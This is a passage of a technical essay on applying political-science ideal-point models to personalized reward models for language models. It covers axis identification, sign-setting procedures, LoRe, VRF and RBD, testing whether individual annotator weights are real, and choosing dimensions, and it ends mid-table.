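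A stricter version of the method, which *Assessing differences in legislators' revealed preferences* describes as common, replaces the priors with exact restrictions. In two dimensions, positions must have mean 0 and variance 1 on each dimension, with no correlation between the dimensions. One reference vote must have a positive β on dimension 1 and exactly zero on dimension 2, and another must have a positive β on dimension 2. The first vote alone then defines the first axis. If that vote's β has length 2, with a standard error of 0.5 at right angles to it, the axis's direction is uncertain by about 14 degrees.

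### Reference comparisons

Unlike political scientists, reward modelers can write the anchor themselves. A reference comparison is a pair of replies that differ on one value and as little as possible on anything else, such as a religious and a secular reply of equal length and warmth.

With K basis rewards, the developer needs K kinds of reference comparison. Put the average embedding difference for each kind into the columns of a matrix D, and let M = V'D, which is a K × K matrix. If M is invertible, choose R = (M')⁻¹ and replace V with VR. Then

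(VR)'D = M⁻¹V'D = I,

so each kind of reference comparison now differs by 1 on its own axis and by 0 on the others. This supplies exactly the K² restrictions that a low-rank reward model needs. The new weights are

R⁻¹w = M'w = D'Vw.

The right-hand side is the annotator's predicted reward difference on the reference comparisons. A weight on the secular axis is therefore the predicted log-odds that the annotator picks the secular reply in the average reference pair. The weight is invariant and has a definite zero, unit and sign.

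In the earlier run whose basis rewards were conciseness plus formality and conciseness minus formality, annotator A had weights (0.25, 0.75). A reference pair that differs by 1 on conciseness alone scores (1, 1) on those basis rewards, and one that differs by 1 on formality alone scores (1, −1). A's predicted log-odds are 0.25 + 0.75 = 1 for the concise reply and 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 for the formal one, which match A's weights from the other run.

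The method needs reference sets that clearly differ from one another. In a library of eleven concepts that Eldagla and colleagues built from such pairs, the directions for "safety" and "values" had a cosine of 0.98. Using both as anchors would make M nearly singular, so small errors would produce large changes in the weights.

The sign of an axis can also depend on which model writes the text pairs. Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write pairs for six concepts from identical instructions. The two resulting directions had a cosine of 0.95 for creativity but −0.25 for repetition, although both sets of text looked correct on inspection. Noise does not explain this, because directions from two halves of one model's pairs agreed at 0.85 or better. An axis anchored on one model's repetition pairs could thus have the opposite sign from an axis anchored on the other's, so averaging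 over several writers is safer.

Bafumi and colleagues had court cases already coded as liberal or conservative, but they did not force their model to agree with the codes, because the coding is imperfect. They estimated each case's direction from the votes and compared it with the code. Fewer than 5% disagreed, and those cases were worth inspecting as possible miscodings or unusual coalitions. The same objection applies if a developer has a language model label every comparison by which reply is more secular, then forces the basis reward to agree with the labels.

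### Axes chosen by variance or simplicity

Potthoff's remedy is principal components analysis, which needs no anchors. The analyst codes votes as 1 or 0 and subtracts each roll call's average. The first dimension is the weighted combination of votes that varies most across legislators. The second is the combination that varies most while being uncorrelated with the first, and so on. Orthogonality and ordering by variance rule out every rotation unless two variances are equal, but they don't determine the sign of each dimension. The first dimension also stays the same when the analyst adds a second, which is not true of the usual methods.

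But values can be correlated, and the ones that vary most aren't always the ones of interest. If people vary equally on economic and social questions, and the two positions correlate at just 0.1, the first component is the sum of the two and the second is their difference, so neither axis is economic or social. The components also depend on the agenda, because doubling the number of votes on a topic increases the variance along it. Potthoff's complaint about arbitrary assumptions therefore applies to this remedy too, though the remedy leaves the analyst fewer decisions.

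Varimax rotation turns the axes further to make each one easier to describe. It maximizes the variance of the squared discriminations across votes or comparisons, summed over the axes. Suppose two comparisons have β = (1, 0) and two have β = (0, 1). On each axis, two of the squares are 1 and two are 0, so the variance is 0.25 and the total is 0.5. After a 45-degree rotation, all the squares are 0.5 and the total is zero, so varimax keeps the original axes.

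Varimax assumes that most comparisons divide people on one value at a time. If the discrimination vectors point in directions spread evenly around a circle, say at 0, 45, 90 and 135 degrees, the total that varimax maximizes is 0.25 at every rotation, so it cannot identify a best one. If the secular replies in a dataset are usually longer, the simplest axis will combine secularism with length. Even when varimax works, it does not determine the order or signs of the axes.

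When a reward model needs axes, Eldagla and colleagues recommend centering the annotators' personal reward directions, Vδᵤ, taking their principal axes, and then applying varimax. Starting from Vδᵤ makes the result independent of the arbitrary choice of basis V. The result still depends on the units of the embedding's dimensions, including those along which real responses hardly differ. To avoid that, a developer can run the same analysis on each annotator's predicted log-odds for a fixed set of comparisons.

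### Matching one run to another

Two training runs can produce the same map at different angles. Procrustes rotation aligns one map as closely as possible with the other. If X₁ and X₂ hold the same people's centered positions in the two runs, it finds the rotation or reflection R that minimizes ‖X₁ − X₂R‖². The solution is R = UW', where U and W come from the singular value decomposition X₂'X₁ = USW'.

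Bayesian analysts use the same idea within a run. In a comment on Andrew Gelman's blog post *Ideal point models* (2004), Jackman described fitting the model with no identifying restrictions and then shifting, scaling and rotating each draw, partly because this was faster. Jackman also conceded that priors do not really solve identification problems unless they fix a parameter exactly. *Parapolitics and Roll-Call Voting in Colombia* (2025) places legislators on a circle and aligns the draws using two of them as references. It rotates each draw so that one reference legislator is at a fixed angle, and keeps the other on the positive side.

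Procrustes rotation assumes that the maps differ only by rotations and reflections. *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation* (2025) proves that this holds, under certain conditions, for a robust version of the roll-call model. In a low-rank reward model, the maps can also differ by stretches and shears, so the developer should first standardize the weights to be uncorrelated and have equal variance.

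Aligning two runs makes them comparable but doesn't make their axes meaningful, because the second map takes on whatever axes the first one had. Alignment can also make two unrelated maps look alike when there are many dimensions and few annotators. A developer can guard against this by estimating R from half of the annotators and measuring the agreement on the other half.

### Issue labels

A researcher can estimate a separate axis for each issue instead of trying to interpret the axes of the whole map. Shin (2024), in *Measuring Issue Specific Ideal Points from Roll Call Votes*, does this with a model called IssueIRT. The user labels votes by issue. The model uses all the votes to place legislators in a space with several dimensions, estimates an axis for each issue from the directions of the votes with that label, and projects the legislators onto each axis. The usual alternative, fitting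 each issue's votes separately, discards information and makes positions on different issues hard to compare.

The issue axes don't have to be perpendicular, so the angle between two of them measures how similarly the issues divide people. Shin found that a regional split over monetary policy crossed party lines in the House in the 1890s, and that polarization grew on 32 separate issues between 1979 and 2023.

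Rotating the map turns the issue axes with it and leaves every projection unchanged. Stretching a dimension would change the angles between the axes, so comparing issues requires fixing the scale of each dimension first. Labels also don't determine which end of an axis is left. The example code for the *issueirt* package multiplies all the estimates by −1 before plotting them.

IssueIRT also assumes that votes with the same label divide people in roughly the same way. Prompt categories, the obvious labels for preference data, fit this assumption badly. One pair of replies to a prompt about religion may differ in how religious they are, while another pair differs in length. Labels should instead describe how the replies differ, in a consistent direction, such as "first reply more secular".

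### City-block distance

The ℓ1 distance between two points is the sum of their absolute differences on each axis. Lee and colleagues write the utility of an option at y for a person at x as −Σₖ wₖ|xₖ − yₖ|, where wₖ is the importance of dimension k.

ℓ1 distance changes when the map rotates. Suppose a person is at (0, 0), option A is at (1, 1) and option B is at (1.7, 0). If both dimensions are equally important, A is 2 away and B is 1.7 away, so the person prefers B. After a 45-degree rotation, A is at (0, 1.41) and B is at (1.2, 1.2). A is then 1.41 away and B is 2.4 away, so the person prefers A. Under straight-line distance, the person prefers A both times. Rotated maps therefore make different predictions under ℓ1 distance, and we can use the votes to distinguish between them.

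Shin, Lim and Park (2025), in *ℓ1-based Bayesian Ideal Point Model for Multidimensional Politics*, show that an ℓ1-based model limits the ambiguity to swaps and sign changes of the axes, instead of infinitely many rotations. In two dimensions, this leaves eight equivalent versions. In simulations with no parties, two parties or several, their method recovered the positions used to generate the data. They also applied it to the House of 1891–1899, where both party and region divided members.

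Using ℓ1 distance requires the strong assumption that people judge options on each dimension separately and add up the shortfalls. If people actually respond to straight-line distance, the method will still return definite axes, but they will be a product of the assumption. Lee and colleagues raise a different objection, that ℓ1 distance makes it harder to see from a map who is close to whom. PAL's ideal-point reward could use ℓ1 distance directly. A linear reward doesn't use a distance, so the nearest substitute is a penalty on the absolute sizes of the discriminations, which also favors particular axes.

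### What annotators' differences can identify

Research in representation learning shows that differences between annotators contain some of the missing information. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) assume that each annotator's reward is linear in a subset of a response's hidden features. They prove that the features annotators share can be recovered up to an invertible transformation if responses and annotators' weights vary enough. For example, if one annotator relies on features 1 to 4 and another on features 3 to 5, the recoverable features are 3 and 4.

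Ng and colleagues want to separate what people value from spurious cues such as length. If every annotator uses all the intended features, and no spurious feature influences every annotator, then the features that all annotators share are exactly the intended ones. If the second condition fails, a bias that every annotator has would be mistaken for a value. Their experiments instead cover the case where the developer already has a measure of the spurious cue.

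The theorem separates features 3 and 4 from the rest, but it does not determine the axes for those two, because any invertible mixture of them is equally valid. A researcher still needs an anchor to identify feature 3.

### LoRe's rule for the weights

Bose and colleagues require each annotator's weights in LoRe to be nonnegative and sum to 1, but this does not uniquely determine the basis rewards. The earlier example, in which two basis rewards moved apart without changing anyone's reward, is one case of a general result.

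Let S be any invertible K × K matrix with nonnegative entries whose columns each sum to 1. We replace the weights w with w\* = Sw and the basis V with V\* = VS⁻¹.

- Every entry of w\* is a sum of products of nonnegative numbers, so it is nonnegative.
- Each column of S sums to 1, so the entries of Sw have the same total as those of w, which is 1.
- V\*w\* = VS⁻¹Sw = Vw, so every annotator's reward is unchanged.

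The new solution therefore satisfies the rule and fits equally well. Because V = V\*S, each old basis reward is a weighted average of the new ones, so the new basis rewards are more extreme unless S only reorders them.

For a 2 × 2 example, let the first row of S be (0.8, 0.3) and the second (0.2, 0.7). Inverting S gives

v₁\* = 1.4v₁ − 0.4v₂ and v₂\* = −0.6v₁ + 1.6v₂.

Suppose the first reply in a comparison is more concise and scores 1 point higher than the second on v₁, while the two replies score equally on v₂.

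| | Original solution | New solution |
|---|---|---|
| Lead under basis reward 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Lead under basis reward 2 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Weights of annotator C | (1, 0) | (0.8, 0.2) |
| Weights of annotator D | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.55, 0.45) |
| C's log-odds for the first reply | 1 | 1 |
| D's log-odds for the first reply | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Basis reward 2 did not depend on conciseness before and now penalizes it, yet every prediction is the same. PAL's prototypes have the same problem because its weights follow the same rule. For example, prototypes at 200 and 400 words could equally be at 120 and 520.

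Counting restrictions gives the same answer. With K basis rewards, K² restrictions are needed, and requiring each annotator's weights to sum to 1 supplies K of them, or 8 of 64 with eight basis rewards. Requiring the weights to be nonnegative only limits how far the basis rewards can move inward. One way to determine everything except the order of the basis rewards is to also require that each has at least one annotator who puts all their weight on it. But the most extreme annotators then define the axes, and with few choices per person, the most extreme estimates are often the noisiest.

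A penalty on V could also select a solution. LoRe's released code includes one that pulls the basis toward the scoring direction of the pretrained reward model. Eldagla and colleagues found that the code loaded the wrong vector, a column from an internal layer of the network, so the penalty pulled the basis toward an arbitrary direction. They corrected this, then compared the methods with the penalty switched off, as in LoRe's published objective.

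The rule also has a drawback, because it excludes negative weights. With a single basis reward, every annotator's weight must be exactly 1, so they all have the same reward. Eldagla and colleagues tested this on sixty simulated annotators with planted likes and dislikes that were often opposed. LoRe predicted 50.9% of held-out choices, about as well as tossing a coin. Their own method, with one basis reward and signed weights, predicted 89.0%.

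LoRe caught up, at 88.8%, when it had two basis rewards. One basis reward can then point in direction v and the other in direction −v, and mixing them in different proportions gives any reward between the two. In general, LoRe's rule requires d + 1 basis rewards for d signed axes.

Real annotators seldom disagree so completely. Eldagla and colleagues fitted one basis reward to 200 Community Alignment annotators five times, and only 13 of the 1,000 resulting weights were negative. But a negative weight in that model reverses the whole shared reward. Someone can dislike formality while agreeing with the majority about everything else, and signed weights represent such a person directly.

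### Setting and reporting a sign

1. **Choose the positive end before looking at the weights.** Write it down in words, for example "positive means more secular".
2. **Build a reference set for each axis.** Use a few dozen pairs from at least two language models and a human writer, and check that length and tone do not favor either end.
3. **Fit the model without a sign constraint.** Fix the rotation by whichever method suits the data, and record which one.
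4. **Set the sign.** Average Δ over the reference pairs, taking the positive reply minus the other, and multiply by the column of V for that axis. If the result is negative, reverse both the column and everyone's weight on it. Do this separately in every run or posterior draw, before averaging anything.
5. **Confirm that no prediction changed.** If any did, the code reversed the column or the weights but not both.
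6. **Check that the reference set separates the two directions.** Match the axes across refits on resampled annotators without using the reference pairs, and plot the result of step 4 before any reversal. If the values straddle zero, the set is as poor an anchor as O'Connor, and the axis should go without a sign until a better one is found.
7. **Compare with something that played no part in setting the sign**, such as annotators' survey answers.

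A report on the axis could then read: "A higher weight on axis 1 raises the predicted chance of choosing the secular reply. We set the sign with 40 reference pairs written by two language models and one person, and the sign was the same in 98 of 100 refits. We chose the rotation by applying varimax to the predicted log-odds." Publishing the reference pairs with the report lets other researchers place their models on the same axis.

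## Estimating individual weights and testing that they are real

Fitting personal reward models produces different weights even for annotators with the same values, because each person makes a limited number of partly random choices. Testing whether the differences are real therefore requires choices kept out of the fit. If they are real, an annotator's own weights should predict those choices better than the population average or another annotator's weights do.

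### Parameters that grow with the data

A roll-call model with n legislators, m roll calls and d dimensions has nd + m(d + 1) parameters, so every new legislator and every new roll call adds some. Clinton and colleagues give the totals for several bodies:

| | Members | Votes held | Parameters, d = 1 | Parameters, d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme Court, 1994–97 | 9 | 213 | 435 | 657 |
| 105th Senate | 100 | 534 | 1,168 | 1,802 |
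| 93rd House | 442 | 917 | 2,276 | 3,635 |
| Senate, 1789–1985 | 1,714 | 37,281 | 76,276 | 115,271 |

Having many parameters is not a problem in itself. In a one-dimensional model, the 93rd House has up to 178 individual votes per parameter, while the Supreme Court has about four. But the usual guarantee that maximum-likelihood estimates approach the truth as data accumulate assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed.

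*Revisiting the Neyman-Scott model* (2013) discusses the classic example of what goes wrong without that assumption. Suppose we measure each person twice and want to know the variance of the measurement error. We don't know anyone's true value, so we use the average of the person's two measurements. The measurements are usually closer to this average than to the true value, so the errors look too small. As we add people, the estimated variance converges to half the correct figure, because each new person adds another unknown true value.

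The same thing happens with votes. Suppose every legislator votes on just two bills, with β = 1 for both and intercepts of 0 and 1. Among legislators who vote Yea exactly once, 73% vote for the first bill, whatever their positions. A joint fit places each of them halfway between the two intercepts, where a gap of 1 would produce only 62%. To reproduce the 73%, the fit must estimate a gap of 2, double the true gap, however many legislators vote.

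Standard errors are also less reliable. Poole and Rosenthal calculated theirs for ideal points by treating the estimated bill parameters as exact, which they acknowledged was invalid.

Each new annotator adds K weights to a low-rank reward model, while the number of other parameters stays fixed. With eight basis rewards, 200 annotators add 1,600 weights to the 32,768 entries in V. The 200 Community Alignment annotators in the study by Eldagla and colleagues supplied only about 27,000 training pairs. The median annotator supplied 225 pairs, including those held out, from about 75 decisions, because each best-of-four choice produces three pairs. By comparison, a member of the 106th House cast about 1,000 votes. Bose and colleagues had even less data per person in PRISM, with an average of fewer than four training examples.

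### Remedies from testing and roll calls

Joint estimates approach the true values when the numbers of people and items grow together, because the data then grow much faster than the parameters (*Estimation Methods for Item Factor Analysis*, 2020). This can hold even when many answers are missing. *Maximum likelihood estimation in the sparse Rasch model* (2025) studies a model with one parameter per person and one per item, in which people answer a random selection of items. It proves that the estimates remain consistent if the number of people answering each item is at least a constant times the logarithm of the total number of people. For the 3,603 annotators in Community Alignment, that logarithm is about 8. Most of the dataset's items have fewer annotators than that, so a reward model has to rely on the embedding instead of estimating each item separately.

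Limiting the size of the parameters also helps, because otherwise an annotator who picks the secular reply every time can get an infinite weight. *Joint Maximum Likelihood Estimation for High-dimensional Exploratory Item Response Analysis* (2017) develops a constrained estimator for large tests and proves that it recovers the item parameters, in a suitable sense, as the numbers of people and items both increase.

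Another remedy treats people's positions as draws from a distribution. *Item Response Theory* (2021) describes marginal maximum likelihood, the most common method for calibrating test items. The method averages over all the positions a person might have, which leaves only the item parameters and the distribution to estimate. The distribution's mean can depend on known facts about a person, such as survey answers, which gives a starting estimate for someone who has made few choices.

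Clinton and colleagues' Bayesian method also starts from a distribution of positions and is valid for samples of any size. W-NOMINATE left out Representative Livingston, who resigned from the 106th House after 19 votes, but the Bayesian method could estimate his position. People in PRISM also made a median of 19 judgments each.

The assumed distribution hardly affects the estimates for most members of Congress, but it strongly affects those for annotators. Suppose weights on a known basis reward vary around the population average with a standard deviation of 0.3. The best estimate then keeps only a fraction 0.3² / (0.3² + s²) of each person's observed departure from that average, where s is the standard error of that person's weight.

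| Choices | Standard error | Share of the departure kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 96% |
| 67 | 0.24 | 60% |
| 19 | 0.46 | 30% |

### LoRe

Bose and colleagues estimate LoRe in four steps:

1. Run every prompt and response through a pretrained reward model and save the embeddings. The pretrained model itself does not change.
2. Fit the basis V and the weights of all "seen" annotators together, minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss. The loss is averaged within each annotator first, so a person with five choices counts as much as a person with fifty.
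3. Keep each annotator's weights nonnegative, with a sum of 1.
4. For a new ("unseen") annotator, freeze V and fit only the K weights to that person's few choices.

The last step takes little computation because it estimates K numbers instead of thousands. But its estimates can only be as good as V, and LoRe's published objective does not limit the size of V. The rule for the weights does not determine the basis rewards uniquely either. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted LoRe to Community Alignment, it reproduced 99.5% of the training choices but predicted only 61% of the held-out ones. The pretrained reward model, with no further training, predicted 64%.

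### Variational reward factorization

LoRe returns one set of weights per annotator and no measure of their uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* describes a method, VRF, that represents each annotator by a normal distribution:

1. A small neural network converts each of the annotator's choices into a normal distribution over a 64-dimensional space.
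2. VRF multiplies these distributions together, which gives confident estimates more influence. On one dimension, an estimate of 1 with variance 1 and an estimate of 0 with variance 4 combine to give 0.8 with variance 0.8.
3. Each basis reward also has a normal distribution in the same space. The closer it is to the annotator's distribution, in both mean and spread, the larger the annotator's weight on it. The weights are again nonnegative and sum to 1.
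4. When the basis rewards disagree about a pair of responses, VRF moves the predicted probability toward 50%. Suppose an annotator has weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and one basis reward puts the first response ahead by 3 while the other puts it behind by 1. The average lead is 1, which would normally give 73%. VRF gives 65%.

Estimating a new annotator's weights takes one pass through the network, which runs in 0.6 milliseconds once the embeddings are available. Methods that fit the weights by optimization take 83 to 114 milliseconds.

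The uncertainty in VRF differs from a standard error for the weights in two ways. The variance in step 2 falls with every added choice, even if the choices contradict each other, unless the network assigns contradictory choices larger variances. Step 4 penalizes disagreement between basis rewards, so a person known to care equally about two conflicting things gets the same discount as a person whose weights are poorly known. The predicted probabilities still improved on PRISM, where the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 0.084 with a Bradley–Terry model to 0.027 with VRF. On a dataset of summaries with 150 training examples per person, the gap rose slightly, from 0.116 to 0.122.

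### Reward Basis Decomposition

Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), by Eldagla and colleagues, models each annotator's weights as w̄ + δᵤ, the population average plus that annotator's deviation from it. RBD estimates V, w̄ and all the deviations together, with separate penalties on Vw̄ and Vδᵤ.

The penalty on individual departures pulls annotators toward the average, much as a normal prior does. But RBD averages the loss over pairs, so doubling everyone's data does not weaken this pull, whereas it would weaken the pull of a fixed prior. A developer who collects more data should therefore tune the penalty again.

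Tuning took 33 runs on validation data. Changing the random starting point shifted validation accuracy by about 0.03, while moving to a neighboring penalty setting shifted it by about 0.001. Eldagla and colleagues therefore started every configuration from the same point, so that they would not choose one because of a lucky start.

The individual part is separate, so it could be tested directly by setting every δᵤ to zero and counting how many held-out predictions got worse.

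### What RBD found in real choices

On Community Alignment, RBD correctly predicted about 67% of held-out choices, three percentage points more than the pretrained reward model. The whole improvement came from the population direction. Removing all the individual departures changed accuracy by −0.0007 ± 0.0019 (pooled over five random seeds and five values of K), or about six of the 9,010 held-out pairs.

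Eldagla and colleagues varied the strength of the penalty from 0 (no penalty) to 16, and the contribution of the individual terms stayed within the noise throughout, so the penalty does not explain the lack of benefit. They also found no benefit among the 141 annotators with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250.

They then fitted RBD to 140 annotators, froze V and w̄, and estimated a departure for each of 60 new people. This should favor individual weights, because nothing else is left to estimate.

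| Pairs from the new annotator | Population direction | With individual departure | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Adapting to the individual never did better than using the population direction for everyone. On both Community Alignment and PRISM, an annotator's own reward direction predicted that person's choices no better than the direction of another annotator chosen at random.

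### Signals that RBD can recover

A method that cannot detect individual differences would produce the same null result, so Eldagla and colleagues tested RBD on differences they had created.

One test used PRISM's real embeddings, removed the existing preference along a chosen direction, and added an artificial one that was positive for half the annotators and negative for the other half. With 15 pairs per person, accuracy was 54% without the artificial preference and about 83% with it. Annotators' own directions predicted 88% of choices, compared with 57% for a single shared direction. PRISM's small number of choices per person is therefore enough to recover a signal of this kind.

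The planted signal was very strong, however, at half the length of a typical embedding difference. If embedding differences were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, their usual component along any one direction would be 1/64 of their length, and the planted preference would be about 32 times as large. The only other strength reported was eight times stronger. We therefore can't tell from this test how strong a preference must be for RBD to detect it.

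The other test used the sixty simulated annotators, whose choices contained no random errors. For 37% of distinct response pairs, at least two annotators had opposite preferences. On one split of the data, a single shared direction predicted 52% of held-out choices, while annotators' own directions predicted 91%. Averaged over four seeds, annotators' own directions were 40 percentage points more accurate than other annotators' directions at predicting their choices.

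Good predictions did not guarantee accurate estimates of individual directions. In related runs that varied the separation between annotators, RBD's estimate for a person was closer to that person's true direction than to anyone else's only about half the time. Two people's reward directions can differ but rank most of the pairs in the data the same way. A model might therefore help personalize responses even if it describes a particular person's values poorly.

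### What the null result leaves possible

On these two datasets and with this embedding, individual departures estimated by RBD do not improve predictions. This is strong evidence against large individual differences that a linear reward could learn from the available choices, but it does not show that the annotators share the same values.

Individual departures from the shared reward may be real but too small to measurably improve accuracy. Suppose the shared reward produces log-odds that vary across pairs with a standard deviation of 1, which gives an accuracy of about 67%. If individual departures add an independent component with a standard deviation of 0.25, knowing them exactly would raise accuracy by 0.6 points. A method that recovered a third of their variance would gain 0.2 points, about the size of the noise in RBD's result. If the departures had a standard deviation of 0.5, the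 same method would gain nearly 0.8 points, which should have been visible.

Accuracy also misses some differences entirely. If most people pick the secular reply 60% of the time and one annotator picks it 90% of the time, the best guess for both is the secular reply. A measure that scores the predicted probabilities would show the difference. For that annotator, the average log loss (the penalty for assigning low probability to what the person chose) is 0.55 using the population's 60% and 0.33 using the correct 90%.

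RBD uses frozen embeddings from a model trained to score general quality, which may not encode the differences people disagree about. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead adjusts the model's internal layers, using one matrix that all annotators share and another for each individual. With five annotators, its best version predicted 74.65% of choices between summaries, against 73.25% for an earlier personalized method. Both methods are personalized, so the 1.4-point difference doesn't measure how much individual information adds.

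Those five annotators supplied 5,373 comparisons each, far more than anyone in Community Alignment. In the same work's theory, adding people does not fully substitute for more data per person. As more annotators join, each needs to contribute less toward estimating the shared matrix, but each person's individual matrix must still be estimated from that person's own choices. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) also derives an error bound that depends on both the number of raters and the number of examples. It reports adapting a model to a new user with a few dozen pairs, so the amount of data needed depends on how strongly people differ and how well the features capture those differences.

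The 200 Community Alignment annotators came from the English part of the data, but 66% of the dataset is not in English. Differences between countries may be larger than any RBD could have found in this sample. The YouGov survey by Zhang and colleagues found wide variation when people chose between responses written to differ in values, so individual differences may be easier to find in data like that.

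### Gains reported for other methods

Other work reports clear benefits from personalization. The table compares the accuracy of personalized models, in percent, with that of a Bradley–Terry model trained on the same data. "Refitted" marks results from the VRF paper's own run of LoRe, which used a different pretrained model. Reddit TL;DR contains people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. PersonalLLM contains simulated users whose tastes are built from ten existing reward models.

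| Data and method | Bradley–Terry | Personalized |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, LoRe as published | 62.5 | 71.0 |
| PRISM, LoRe refitted | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| PRISM, VRF | 60.1 | 61.8 |
| Reddit TL;DR, LoRe as published | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| Reddit TL;DR, LoRe refitted | 60.9 | 61.7 |
| Reddit TL;DR, VRF | 60.9 | 62.9 |
| PersonalLLM, LoRe as published | 86.4 | 93.8 |
| PersonalLLM, LoRe refitted | 90.4 | 89.0 |
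| PersonalLLM, VRF | 90.4 | 95.3 |

LoRe's published result on PRISM is the hardest to reconcile with RBD's. LoRe was 71.0% accurate for both seen and unseen annotators, despite having about four examples per annotator.

Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe's released preprocessing code stored the chosen response as plain text and the rejected response as a list, so the rejected one reached the reward model with brackets and quotation marks around it. A model could identify the chosen response by its lack of brackets. The test data had the same flaw, so held-out accuracy was about 0.98. All the basis rewards converged on the direction that detected the formatting. When both responses were formatted alike, accuracy fell to about 0.59, no better than the pretrained reward model's.

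After corresponding with the LoRe researchers, Eldagla and colleagues attribute the higher published accuracies to this flaw. The flaw does not explain every detail, since the published figure for PRISM is 71%, not 98%, and a Bradley–Terry model given the same text could also have exploited the brackets. But LoRe's published advantage on PRISM should not count as evidence for individual weights, especially since it disappeared when the VRF researchers refitted LoRe.

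VRF's 1.7-point advantage on PRISM is more credible, but it may come from the terms VRF adds to limit overfitting rather than from individual information. Without the term that keeps basis rewards apart, VRF's accuracy on PRISM drops to 58.2%, below Bradley–Terry. Comparing the full model with a version that gives everyone the same weights would test whether individual weights contribute to the advantage.

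High accuracy on a personalization benchmark does not prove that individual weights are real. Reward models score 70–75% on *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) without seeing any user's profile, because much of what individuals ask for, such as clear structure, is what most people want. Labeled choices may also add little to other information about a person. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) found that a method using only a profile of each user's content matched the best of several personalized reward models, within noise, on three sets of reviews. It scored outputs by their textual overlap with a reference text, a rough proxy for what a user would prefer.

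### A test procedure for individual weights

1. **Split by prompt.** Put each prompt, with all its responses, entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data, for every annotator. If the same responses appear on both sides, a model can memorize which one usually wins.
2. **Tune a shared model equally carefully.** Compare the full model with the same model after setting every departure to zero, and with a separately fitted Bradley–Terry model. A personalized model that only beats an overfitted baseline has shown nothing about individuals.
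3. **Compare own and other-person directions.** Predict each annotator's held-out choices with that person's direction, then with those of several other people, and average the difference over annotators. In data like PRISM, where people chose their own topics, compare annotators who discussed similar topics.
4. **Plant signals of several strengths.** Start with one that the method recovers easily and weaken it until recovery fails. Use the real embeddings, the real number of choices per person and realistic random errors. The weakest signal recovered shows what a null result can rule out.
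5. **Shuffle the annotator IDs.** Keep all the choices but reassign who made them, ideally among people who judged the same prompt, and keep the pairs from one best-of-four choice together. Refit and repeat step 3. If the real advantage is larger than in all of 99 shuffles, the p-value is 0.01. An RBD fit to 200 annotators takes about three minutes on an ordinary processor, so 99 shuffles take about five hours.
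6. **Shuffle the choices too.** Swap "chosen" and "rejected" at random in the raw file, before any formatting, and run everything again. Held-out accuracy should be close to 50%. With LoRe's formatting flaw it would have stayed near 98%, because the code would have put brackets around whichever response carried the label "rejected". Shuffling after the embedding step would have missed this.
7. **Repeat over seeds, splits and annotators.** Use the same starting points for the models being compared, and train until the results stop changing. Resample whole annotators to calculate the uncertainty, because variation between seeds does not show how much the result depends on who was in the sample.
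8. **Report log loss as well as accuracy.** This can reveal differences in the strength of a preference that never change which response the model predicts.

Individual weights pass if they predict held-out choices better than the shared model, if each person's own direction predicts their choices better than other people's directions do, and if the advantage disappears when the annotator IDs are shuffled. If the weights fail but the test recovers the planted signals, the developer can report the weakest signal recovered as an upper limit on differences of that kind. If the test misses even strong planted signals, it can't show whether the annotators differ, and the developer needs more choices per person or a better estimator.

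## Choosing the number of dimensions

A researcher has to choose the number of dimensions before fitting a model. Fit alone cannot determine this number, because every added dimension lets the model reproduce more of the recorded choices. Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014), in *Polarization and Ideology*, point out that a spatial model with one fewer dimension than there are legislators can always reproduce every vote. The researcher needs to know whether an added dimension captures a division that would reappear in new choices or only noise in the recorded ones.

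### Classification rates and APRE

The classification rate is the share of individual votes that a model gets right, when it predicts whichever side has a probability above 50%. A high rate can mean little, because on lopsided votes anyone can do well by guessing the majority side. APRE, the aggregate proportional reduction in error, allows for this. Always guessing the majority side produces one error for each vote in the minority, so

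APRE = (total minority votes − total model errors) / total minority votes.

Here is an example with three roll calls in a chamber of 100 members.

| | Minority votes | Model errors | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll call 1 | 40 | 12 | 0.70 |
| Roll call 2 | 30 | 9 | 0.70 |
| Roll call 3 | 10 | 9 | 0.10 |
| Total | 80 | 30 | 0.625 |

The APRE is 50/80, or 0.625. The classification rate is 90%, but guessing the majority side on every vote already gets 73%. Some researchers instead average the three shares in the last column. This gives a lower figure, 0.5, because the lopsided vote then counts as much as each close one.

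Guessing the majority is equivalent to using a roll-call model with no dimensions, in which every β is zero and only the item intercept α remains. In that model, all members have the same probability of voting Yea on a given item. APRE therefore measures how much the dimensions improve on its predictions.

APRE is undefined when each pair of responses has only one judge, because the formula divides by the total number of minority votes, which is then zero. Adding a few judges does not fully solve the problem, because the majority guess comes from the same votes it is supposed to predict and so looks more accurate than it is. If 70% of annotators would choose the first reply, predicting that reply for everyone is wrong 30% of the time, but the minority averages only 21% of the votes with two judges per pair and 29% with ten.

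For preference data, the right baseline is the shared population reward, which also has no dimensions of disagreement but can predict choices on pairs that nobody has judged. The counterpart of APRE is then the share of the shared reward's errors on held-out choices that the personalized model removes. On Community Alignment, the shared reward gets about 33% of held-out choices wrong, so a personalized model that got 30% wrong would remove 9% of those errors. Measured against a coin toss, the same model would remove 40% of the errors, but most of that reduction would come from the shared reward.

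### One dimension or two in the 105th Senate

Jackman's analysis of the 105th Senate shows how much the number of dimensions chosen can depend on the measure used to choose it. The table compares the one-dimensional model with the two-dimensional one, which used priors on two NATO votes to fix the second axis. Lower values of the last two measures are better.

| | One dimension | Two dimensions |
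|---|---|---|
| Votes classified correctly | 87.78% | 88.62% |
| Share of errors removed, averaged over roll calls | 0.524 | 0.561 |
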